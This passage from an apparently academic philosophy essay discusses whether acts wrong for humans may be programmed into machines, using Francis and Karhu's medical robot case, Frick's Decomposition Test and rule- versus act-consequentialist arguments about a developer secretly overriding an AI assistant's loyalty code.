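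Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming differ from reasons for helping in this way. They add that the argument fails for large fleets. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of the relevant kind of collision, a company that sells 100,000 cars should expect about ten such collisions, and the chance of none is only about 0.0045 per cent (0.9999^100,000). The same applies to an assistant with many users, because its developer should expect many conflicts even if each user rarely encounters one.

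### When nobody knows who will be harmed

The second of Francis and Karhu's own arguments concerns what the programmer knows. In their Medical Robot case, three unconscious patients have the same disease. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. The disease will develop into an A, B or AB stage, each equally likely, and all three patients will get the same stage. Each stage is harmless to the patient whose blood type matches it and kills the other two. A drug would cure those two but kill the patient who would otherwise have survived. The robot must give it to all three or to none.

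| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| **B** | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| **AB** | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

In Case One, a human directs the robot and knows which stage the disease has reached. If it is stage A, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would have been fine, to save the other two. Most people would object to that. In Case Two, the disease has developed, but the human doesn't know which stage it has reached. The drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible. In Case Three, the disease hasn't developed yet, and someone must decide irreversibly whether the robot will give the drug when it does. The patients' risks are the same as in Case Two, so deciding that the robot will give it seems permissible too.

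If so, we may program the robot to do in Case Three what a human may not do in Case One.

Defenders of the Reduction to Acts Thesis can appeal to a principle proposed by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, the principle requires you to rank them that way now. So if giving the drug is wrong in every row of the table, it is wrong even for someone who doesn't know which row applies.

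Francis and Karhu reply that this principle fits badly with common-sense morality. Many people think we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. But trucks that deliver painkillers will almost certainly cause a few fatal accidents. If we knew who would die, we would have to stop the deliveries, so the principle would require us to stop them now, which hardly anybody believes we should do.

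They also argue directly for giving the drug, using a version in which each patient has a separate dose that affects nobody else. Ali's dose halves his risk of death, so a doctor may give it to him, just as she may perform an operation with a 1/3 risk of death on a patient whose cancer would otherwise have a 2/3 chance of killing him. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle. Giving one patient a dose makes no difference to whether another should have one, so the doctor may give all three, even though acts that are permissible one at a time aren't always permissible together. Giving all three doses has the same effects as giving the drug in Case Two.

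The argument depends on the common-sense judgement that killing the healthy patient in Case One is wrong. An act consequentialist rejects that judgement if the case has no further effects. She thinks a human may give the drug in all three cases because two lives are worth more than one, so for her Medical Robot doesn't reveal any difference between humans and machines. She has to rely on cases like the hostage robots to show one.

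A rule consequentialist might accept the judgement for his own reasons. If doctors were willing to kill a healthy patient whenever this would save two others, people would be afraid to go to hospital. They would have less to fear from a public policy that halved everybody's risk. So the ideal code could forbid doctors to give the drug in Case One but permit programmers to arrange for it to be given in Case Three.

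Francis and Karhu's argument requires only that everyone's advance interest provide some justification for a program. They don't claim that it is always enough, and they mention an ambulance that can't brake for pedestrians when stopping would cause more deaths on board, and machines that select healthy people and kill them for their organs. Both might reduce everyone's risk of death, but most people would find them abhorrent.

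L can have this kind of justification too. If 1,000 people all have assistants and expect to benefit equally, each can expect 1 unit under L and 0.85 under M. Any of them might lose an appointment to somebody else's assistant, but it is still in everyone's interest that the assistants have L. But a person who can't afford an assistant will sometimes be the stranger under L and never the user, so the developer can't justify L to her by pointing to what she might have gained.

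### Must every stage be justifiable?

Johann Frick thinks that people still have to justify an act when they get a machine to do it for them. His Decomposition Test applies to any procedure with distinct stages, each involving the voluntary act of an agent or of a substitute such as a programmed machine. We may adopt the procedure only if what it requires at every stage can be justified to each person at that time. Programming the medical robot fails this test because, when the robot acts, giving the drug will kill a particular healthy patient.

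Frick supports the test with a case about a hundred children with paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that selects ten of them by a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process, even if a 90 per cent chance of a cure is in every child's interest. But he would allow the doctor to give all the children a pill that has a 90 per cent chance of curing each child and a 10 per cent chance of killing them. He thinks the cases differ because the automatic process does something to the ten selected children that nobody could justify to them at the time.

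Francis and Karhu answer with a variation. The doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random. Other people then experiment on the bodies and cure the rest. None of the children had objected to these experiments. When the doctor presses the button, nobody knows who will die, and the later experiments harm no living child. Both stages therefore seem to pass Frick's test, at least if advance interests can justify the pill. Yet pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting the automatic process. Francis and Karhu conclude that both are wrong because they involve killing children to use their bodies.

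This weakens Frick's argument for the test, but it doesn't refute the test, which gives only a necessary condition. Frick could say that the button is wrong for one reason and the automatic process is wrong for two.

Francis and Karhu's more fundamental objection is that machines aren't moral agents. We can ask whether someone was justified in programming or deploying a machine that kills. They think that once we have answered this for every human act involved, nothing is left to justify at the moment of the killing. This assumes that nobody can still intervene, since a person who could stop the machine and doesn't would have to justify not stopping it.

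After rejecting the Reduction to Acts Thesis, they tentatively suggest a Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. It holds that we may program a machine to do an act in a certain situation if and only if an impartial human who faced the same pattern of situations could permissibly acquire a disposition to do it. The developer's choice is then compared with that of a human assistant who could choose to become loyal to clients, rather than one deciding about a single appointment.

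They aren't sure this thesis is true either. Acquiring an immoral disposition may be bad for a person, if living morally is part of living well, and a machine has no life that could go badly. It may also be bad in itself for people to have immoral dispositions. Perhaps the world would be worse if you became disposed to torture llamas, even if you never met one. If so, we could sometimes give machines dispositions that we shouldn't acquire ourselves.

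### If the AI is not a moral agent

Francis and Karhu argue that the machines of 2023 were not moral agents, because they couldn't be made better or worse off, weren't responsible for what they did, and couldn't have moral duties or respond to them. Most participants in Chen and Xie's 2026 survey thought that a repair robot should divert a runaway train, but this needn't mean that they attributed a duty to the robot. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a toaster ought to toast bread, in the sense that a toaster that doesn't is defective. Francis and Karhu observe that, in this sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire when it receives a properly authorised order, even if the target is an innocent civilian.

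If the assistant isn't a moral agent, its booking is neither right nor wrong. The stranger has still lost something, and the world is 5 units worse off than if she had got the appointment. That is bad, as a late frost would be, but nobody has acted wrongly. So there is no blameless wrongdoing, and global consequentialists have nobody to give conflicting instructions to.

The claim that the assistant ought to have helped the stranger might still describe a duty that someone else had. Ord discusses John Broome's example of Julie, who ought to have more work to do. The duty to get her more work could be Julie's or her boss's. If the assistant has no duties, only a human could have had a duty to get the stranger her appointment. The developer had no such duty if L was the best code she could install.

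Other people can act wrongly even if the developer and the assistant haven't. Francis and Karhu mention a weapon that its programmers designed for areas without civilians. If an army uses it in a crowded place, the army is presumably at fault. Similarly, a clinic could act wrongly by using an assistant with L to schedule emergency surgery, and a user could act wrongly by asking for the last appointment when she knows that a sick neighbour needs it.

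### If it is one

The reasons for denying that AI systems are moral agents are partly independent of one another. A baby can suffer without having any duties, and a company has legal duties although it feels nothing, so an AI system might have obligations without having any welfare. The important question is whether it can respond to moral reasons. A current assistant can explain why it has L, apply it to a case nobody foresaw and change its answer when someone points out a fact it missed. Some people would count that as responding to reasons, and others would call it an imitation of people who do. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to rely mostly on Claude's judgement makes the question important in practice.

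If the assistant is a moral agent, its acts may be wrong even if the developer had good reasons for installing L, just as a person with a good upbringing can still act wrongly. Rule consequentialists hold that the booking is right if the ideal code for assistants requires it. Parfit's view implies that the booking is wrong but blameless.

Frick's test also becomes harder to dismiss. When the medical robot gives the drug, it knows which stage the disease has reached, so it is in the same position as the human in Case One. If it is an agent, it knowingly kills a healthy patient and, by common-sense standards, acts wrongly. The program still gave everyone a better chance of surviving, but the programmers could no longer say that nobody would have to justify the killing when it happened.

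The developer may also have to count the assistant's wrong acts themselves against L. Francis and Karhu mention the view that wrong acts by people make the world worse in themselves, whereas "wrong" acts by machines don't. Suppose the assistant is a moral agent and each of its wrong acts takes away *w* units. Under L, ten of its acts are wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion, so L yields 1,000 − 10*w*, while M still yields 850. The developer should then install L unless *w* is more than 15, which is three times the good that each of those ten acts forgoes. Most act consequentialists would set *w* at zero, since they think an act is wrong only because of the good it fails to do.

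Even with *w* at zero, an act-consequentialist developer is in an odd position if she creates an agent that can work out what it ought to do. To get 1,000 units, she has to create an agent that reliably does what she believes is wrong. An assistant that recognised that the stranger should have the appointment, and acted on this, would behave like M and lose its users' trust.

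## May the developer override the code when breaking it would do more good?

The developer has installed L and told her users so, but she can still change the assistant's bookings herself. The assistant gives the last convenient appointment to its user, and the developer notices that a stranger needed it more. This is one of the ten cases in which breaking L would add 5 units of good. Moving the booking would take her a few seconds.

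Whether act consequentialism favours moving it depends on how likely users are to find out. Suppose that users who learned of an override would withhold information, as they do from M, and that this would lose 200 units. The override gains 5 units, so if the chance of users finding out is *p*, its expected value is 5 − 200*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 2.5 per cent. Secretly installing M gained 50 units and risked the same loss, so it was worthwhile at any chance below 25 per cent.

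The 2.5 per cent threshold applies at the start, when users still have 1,000 decisions in which to withhold information, at a loss of 0.2 units each. With 100 decisions left, discovery would cause a loss of 20 units, so she should override if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. With fewer than 25 left, she should override even if everybody is certain to notice.

### How a policy of overrides turns L into M

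She can repeat this calculation when the other nine cases come up. If each override has an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, users have about an 18 per cent chance of discovering at least one of the ten. The average loss is then at most 37 units and the gain is 50, so an act consequentialist whose users suspect nothing should make all ten overrides.

The assistant would still have L, and inspectors would confirm this. But users deal with the assistant and its developer together, and the pair would choose M's act in all 1,000 decisions. To find the ten cases, the developer would also have to look through everyone's requests, which users might mind more than losing an appointment.

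Users can react without catching her changing a booking. If they know that she is an act consequentialist who can change bookings, the total will be 850 units, the same as if she had installed M.

The developer can't easily promise to override the code only near the end. Suppose users know that she will withdraw the assistant after 1,000 decisions. They can work out that she has nothing to lose in the last 25, so they will stop confiding in the assistant by then. An override with 50 decisions left can then spoil only 25 of them, so she has reason to make that one too, and users can also work this out. The same reasoning applies to each earlier block of 25, back to the first decision. Trust needn't break down in practice, because few users will follow the argument through forty steps, and a developer who plans to sell another assistant still has trust to lose after the last decision.

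She still has reason to bind herself before anyone uses the assistant, and a fairly light check may be enough. Suppose outside auditors pick one booking in twenty at random and compare it with what L requires. Each early override then has at least a 5 per cent chance of discovery, so it gains her 5 units but loses her 10 on average. She will not override those bookings, and users who know about the audits can count on that. The auditors would have to check more bookings towards the end, when she has less trust to lose. The audits are worthwhile if they use up less than the 150 units that L gains over M.

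### Does rule consequentialism make her worship rules?

Suppose the developer has no auditors, her users suspect nothing, and the chance of discovery is 1 per cent. The override is now worth 3 units on average. A rule consequentialist would still forbid it, for the same reason he forbids secretly installing M.

Smart had this kind of case in mind when he accused rule utilitarians of superstition. He found it "monstrous" to suppose that someone who is sure of her calculations should obey a rule when breaking it would do more good, just as the navigator would be foolish to steer by his almanack.

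In another of Smart's examples, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital would do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart thought the hospital should get the money, though he was fairly sure that he himself would keep the promise.

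Smart accepted that people who can't trust their own calculations do better to stick to rules. The developer has nothing to gain from the stranger's appointment, but she may be too confident that nobody will find out. If the chance of discovery is really 3 per cent, the override loses 1 unit on average. An act consequentialist could therefore praise developers who never override the code, even when one of them should have. Smart would have praised a man who dived into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saved a stranger who turned out to be Hitler. He thought the rescue was wrong, but that praising it encourages a kind of courage that usually does good.

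The remaining case is one in which the developer is both sure and correct. A rule consequentialist will ask what would happen if every developer did the same. Smart, following A. K. Stout, distinguishes predicting that her act will lead others to act likewise from merely imagining that they do. Smart thinks only the prediction matters, and a secret override won't influence other developers. But it may well make it easier for her to override L in the other nine cases, which would increase the risk of discovery.

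### The charge of incoherence

The charge that rule consequentialism is incoherent, discussed earlier in connection with the careful developer's review, also applies to overrides. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (Card, 2007) discusses a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. If only its good effects justify the rule against such convictions, ignoring the effects of the riot seems arbitrary.

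Hooker replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this would be incoherent only if rule consequentialism contained an overriding commitment to maximise the good. He finds only two claims in the theory, that we should select rules solely by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither implies that each act should do as much good as possible. The theory's followers don't need that commitment either. Like Sue in the earlier example, they may care most about acting in ways that are impartially defensible.

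Several critics have tried to revive the charge of inconsistency. Card argues that Hooker's theory is still either inconsistent or "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism", because it now requires something other than good consequences to have ultimate moral value. Hooker could defend the theory by saying that it fits our moral convictions, but Card objects that this fit adds no consequentialist value to the acts themselves.

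Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, replies that fitting our convictions and justifying them impartially are tests for a moral theory, not further goods for people to promote. Similarly, a physicist can prefer the simpler of two theories without thinking that the planets ought to move more simply. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that rule-consequentialism passes the tests.

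Arneson (2005), in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, also develops the charge. Wall (2009), in *Hooker’s Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience*, criticises the foundations of Hooker's theory, particularly its attempt to maximise well-being while understanding well-being as several different goods. Wall doubts that any revision could protect such a theory from the standard criticisms.

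### A developer who chose L for its results

Hooker admits that his reply is less convincing if the case for rule consequentialism starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences, since that is very close to a commitment to maximising the good. Many developers would start there. Suppose ours chose L because its total was 1,000 units and the alternative's was 850. When the stranger's case comes up, the same concern for the total favours an override. If she refuses because L forbids it, she has to explain why consequences decided her choice of L but don't decide this case.

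*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes a related mistake, which is to argue that rule consequentialism is correct because morality aims at good consequences and accepting rule consequentialism would have the best ones. Hooker objects that a theory might be useful to accept and still be false. Similarly, L may be the most useful code for an assistant to have and still give the wrong answer about the stranger. Its usefulness is a reason for the developer to install it, but not evidence that it is right in each of the ten cases.

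Another developer could make the same comparison because the designers' rules require her to choose a code that she can reasonably expect to do a lot of good. The rules also require her to publish the code and keep to it. A trustee's job similarly requires her to compare investments and look for a good return, but it also limits what she may do with the money once she has found one. When the stranger's case comes up, this developer consults the same rules as before, and they forbid the override, so she can be consistent in a way that the first developer can't.

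Nobody could tell these developers apart by watching them choose L, but only the first would secretly install M if she was unlikely to be caught.

### What reason does she have to leave the booking alone?

Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, thinks Hooker answers the usual incoherence objection but not a version about moral reasons. If a moral theory is correct, people should have decisive moral reason to do what it requires. Rule consequentialists rank codes by how much good they would do, which suggests that more good is better. It is natural to add that the more good an act does, the more moral reason we have to do it. The developer then has more moral reason to move the booking than to leave it, although the ideal code forbids moving it.

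In one of several replies Rajczi considers, a rule consequentialist could say that people matter fundamentally, and that their welfare matters because they do. The value of people may well give us reasons not to hurt them or lie to them, and the ideal code may forbid both. But this agreement could be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the right way to value people is to follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone accepted them.

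Parfit also defended those rules as the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. Rajczi agrees that this defence can make the theory coherent. But it also makes the theory less consequentialist, because the deepest reason the rules are right is now that everyone could rationally will them, rather than that they do good.

A rule consequentialist might instead insist that if the ideal code requires an act, that is simply a decisive moral reason to do it. Rajczi considers this position consistent but puzzling. Smart thought it made no more sense than picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had played. If the stranger asks why the appointment went to someone else, the developer can say that interfering would have broken the rules it would be best for developers to accept. The stranger may point out that most developers don't accept those rules,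 and then it is hard to see what the developer could add.

Rajczi concludes that this is a real drawback but not a fatal one. Every major moral theory has drawbacks, so we have to compare the theories as wholes.

Law objects that Hooker's reply leaves the theory without enough support, and this objection is harder to answer for overrides than for ordinary promises. Hooker appeals to our considered moral convictions, but few people have settled convictions about when a developer may change an assistant's bookings. Most people do have settled convictions about keeping one's word, so a developer who has announced L can appeal to those. A developer who has announced nothing has much less support from common-sense morality for leaving the booking alone.

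### One agent or two

A developer who maximises the good can install a rule-bound assistant without contradicting herself. She chooses L because she expects it to yield 1,000 units. The assistant books appointments as L requires, and if it doesn't aim to maximise the good, its bookings can't conflict with any such aim of its own. Likewise, a charity that wants to save as many lives as possible can hire an accountant who will never bend the rules, even for a good cause, and who needn't share the charity's reasons for wanting such an accountant.

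The developer loses this defence once she can change the booking herself. L applies only to the assistant, and her own aim is to produce as much good as she can. If the chance of discovery is above 2.5 per cent, she can leave the booking alone to protect her users' trust, which is consistent with that aim. If the chance is 1 per cent, she has to change the booking or find a reason not to that doesn't depend on how much good her act will do.

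An assistant that wanted to maximise the good and could suspend L whenever it liked would face the same tension. At every booking it would have to decide, like the developer, whether to suspend L, and its users would have the same reason to distrust it.

She could separate the roles again by putting an operations team in charge of the bookings and allowing it to change a booking only when the assistant has failed to follow L. The team would then have its own rule to follow and no duty to maximise anything. But if she can phone the team and tell it to help the stranger, she is still deciding about the booking.

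### Programming a machine and then stopping it

Francis and Karhu face a similar difficulty, which they call the circumvention problem, with their medical robot. They think we may program the robot to give the drug while nobody knows which patient it will kill, but that a human who knows may not give it. Suppose the disease reaches stage A, and a doctor sees that the robot is about to kill Ali to save Bianca and Annabelle, and she can still switch it off. It seems she was right to program the robot to give the drug, and would now be right to stop it.

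The doctor would save one life but lose two, whereas the developer would interfere to do more good. But in both cases the reason for the program no longer seems to apply. The robot's program was justified because it improved everyone's chances of survival, but the doctor now knows who will die. Installing L was justified by its effect on users, but the developer expects users not to notice her override.

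Francis and Karhu think it irrational to program a machine when you can foresee that you will later circumvent the program. Since following the correct moral theory can't be irrational, the correct theory can't require this. They add that even one possible case would be a problem, so replying that such cases are rare wouldn't help.

Their first solution is to limit their claim to machines whose programs nobody can circumvent, or whose programmers can prevent anyone from circumventing them. If we have good reasons to program a machine in some way, we also have reasons to ensure that we won't interfere with it later. The developer could therefore permanently give up her control over the bookings.

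Francis and Karhu allow that there may be practical reasons against the developer locking herself out of changing the code, and these reasons could be serious for an AI system. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant will cause a disaster worth −2,000 units, which the developer could prevent by changing its code. If she locks herself out, she secures the 1,000 units from L but loses an average of 200 to the disaster, leaving 800. If she keeps full control and users expect her to override L, the total is 850. She would do better than either with a lock that blocked small overrides but still let her make emergency changes.

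Francis and Karhu defend their limit by arguing that someone who faces a series of choices should take into account what she knows she will do later. If the doctor knows that she will switch the robot off, she gains nothing by programming it to give the drug. Similarly, a developer who knows that she will override L in all ten cases can't count on the 1,000 units that L yields among trusting users. She has to compare M with an assistant that will act like M once she overrides it. If she wants L's results, she must first change what she will do later, for example by arranging the audits.

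Foresight helps her to plan around her future overrides, but it doesn't settle whether any of them would be wrong.

### Sticking to the plan

Francis and Karhu also suggest that being permitted to program a machine in a certain way may make it permissible to leave the program alone later. They compare this to a lottery. Ten people, none of whom can give or withhold consent, will share some resources. An equal division gives each person 10 units, while an unequal one gives eight people 12 units each and the other two 5 each. If a fair lottery decides who gets the smaller shares, each person can expect 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 units, which is better than 10.

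After the draw, whoever controls the resources could still divide them equally. Francis and Karhu think that an equal division might have been best without a lottery, but that once there has been one, we should follow the result. They think this might hold even if somebody else ran the lottery. Similarly, a doctor might be allowed to leave the robot running because its program gave every patient a better chance. This is harder to accept than following the lottery's result, since Ali will die and the unlucky two lose only 5 units each.

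The developer can use this argument if the stranger has an assistant too, because the stranger was just unlucky this time under an arrangement that was in her own interest. The argument doesn't work for people who can't afford an assistant.

The philosopher Edward McClennen called a related idea "resolute choice". A resolute person carries out a plan because it was the best one to adopt, even if she would otherwise prefer to abandon it when the time comes. A resolute developer decides never to make small overrides and sticks to that decision when she meets the stranger's case. If users can tell that she is resolute, she gets 1,000 units without needing auditors or locks.

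Francis and Karhu refer readers to Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) for criticism of resolute choice. A common objection is that the rational choice now depends on what one can still bring about, and a past plan doesn't change that. Users already trust the developer, and a secret override probably won't change their trust. If she leaves the stranger without the appointment only because she once planned to, she seems to worship her plan as Smart's opponents worship their rules.

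An act consequentialist has to accept this objection, because she thinks a plan matters only for its effects. She can still advise the developer to become resolute if that will earn users' trust. She can then call each missed override wrong but blameless, as Parfit said of Clare's rescue of her child. A rule consequentialist doesn't need the plan, since the designers' rules apply to the developer whether or not she made one. On Suikkanen's hybrid theory, the developer should leave the booking alone if the value of acting honestly, relative to her, exceeds the 3 units she expects from the override.

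### An exception for disasters

The designers' rules might tell developers to leave their assistants' decisions alone unless an override would prevent a disaster. Hooker also uses his exception for disasters to answer the charge of rule worship. This only partly answers Smart, who objected to keeping a rule when breaking it would prevent "some avoidable misery". The stranger's loss of 5 units is avoidable misery but not a disaster, so the exception doesn't cover it.

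Card complains that Hooker never explains how the exception fits the rest of his theory, and Wall notes that Arneson also argues against including it. For overrides, at least, the explanation seems simple. Most users would want a developer to step in to prevent a death, even if this meant losing an appointment, so they would trust her almost as much if she announced that she would do this. The exception then belongs in the code because, like every other rule, it makes the code do more good.

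L already requires the assistant to help a stranger when this will prevent a disaster. So the developer needs to step in only if the assistant has missed the danger, or if she and the assistant disagree about what counts as a disaster. Suppose a stranger with a kidney stone will be in agony for two days without the appointment. The assistant may consider this a misfortune, while the developer considers it a disaster. If she overrides the assistant whenever they disagree in such cases, users can no longer predict what will happen by reading L.

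The exception is vague, as Hooker admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia. How bad the harm must be also seems to depend on which rule someone would have to break to prevent it. Preventing a harm may justify a lie but not a theft, and the harm would have to be much worse to justify physically harming an innocent person. Overriding the code may involve breaking a public commitment, reading private requests and taking something from a user, so it isn't obvious which threshold a developer should use.

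The encyclopedia also describes Christopher Woodard's suggestion that we always have some reason to prevent harm, and that preventing disaster isn't a special kind of reason that beats all others. The exception applies when the reason to prevent harm outweighs the reasons against. On this view, the stranger's need counted in favour of the override even when only 5 units were at stake. The developer can then tell the stranger that the need counted but was outweighed, which is a better answer than that it was irrelevant. It is still just as hard to tell when the exception applies.

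Woollard argues that some vagueness here doesn't weaken rule consequentialism. Hooker's reply to Card defends his rule about helping others in a similar way, saying that a less vague rule probably wouldn't give plausible answers in enough situations. An exact limit for overrides, such as 100 units, would also require developers to estimate the units themselves, and a developer who wanted to help the stranger with the kidney stone could easily reach an estimate just over the limit.

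The designers' rules can specify exactly who decides, even if they leave "disaster" vague. Suppose that 1,000 decisions include one real disaster and *k* other cases that the developer mistakes for disasters. An override would prevent the real disaster, for a gain of 500 units, but each mistaken override loses 20 units, mostly in trust. If she decides alone, the exception for disasters is worth 500 − 20*k* units.

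Now suppose that an outsider has to agree to each override. He agrees to one in five of the developer's mistaken overrides, and he has a 10 per cent chance of blocking the one that would prevent the real disaster. The exception is then worth 450 − 4*k* on average. Requiring his agreement is an improvement if the developer would make at least four mistakes. If she would make 30, letting her decide alone loses 100 units, which is worse than having no exception, while requiring the outsider's agreement still gains 330. In a borderline case, neither of them need be mistaken, but the developer still can't settle it alone.
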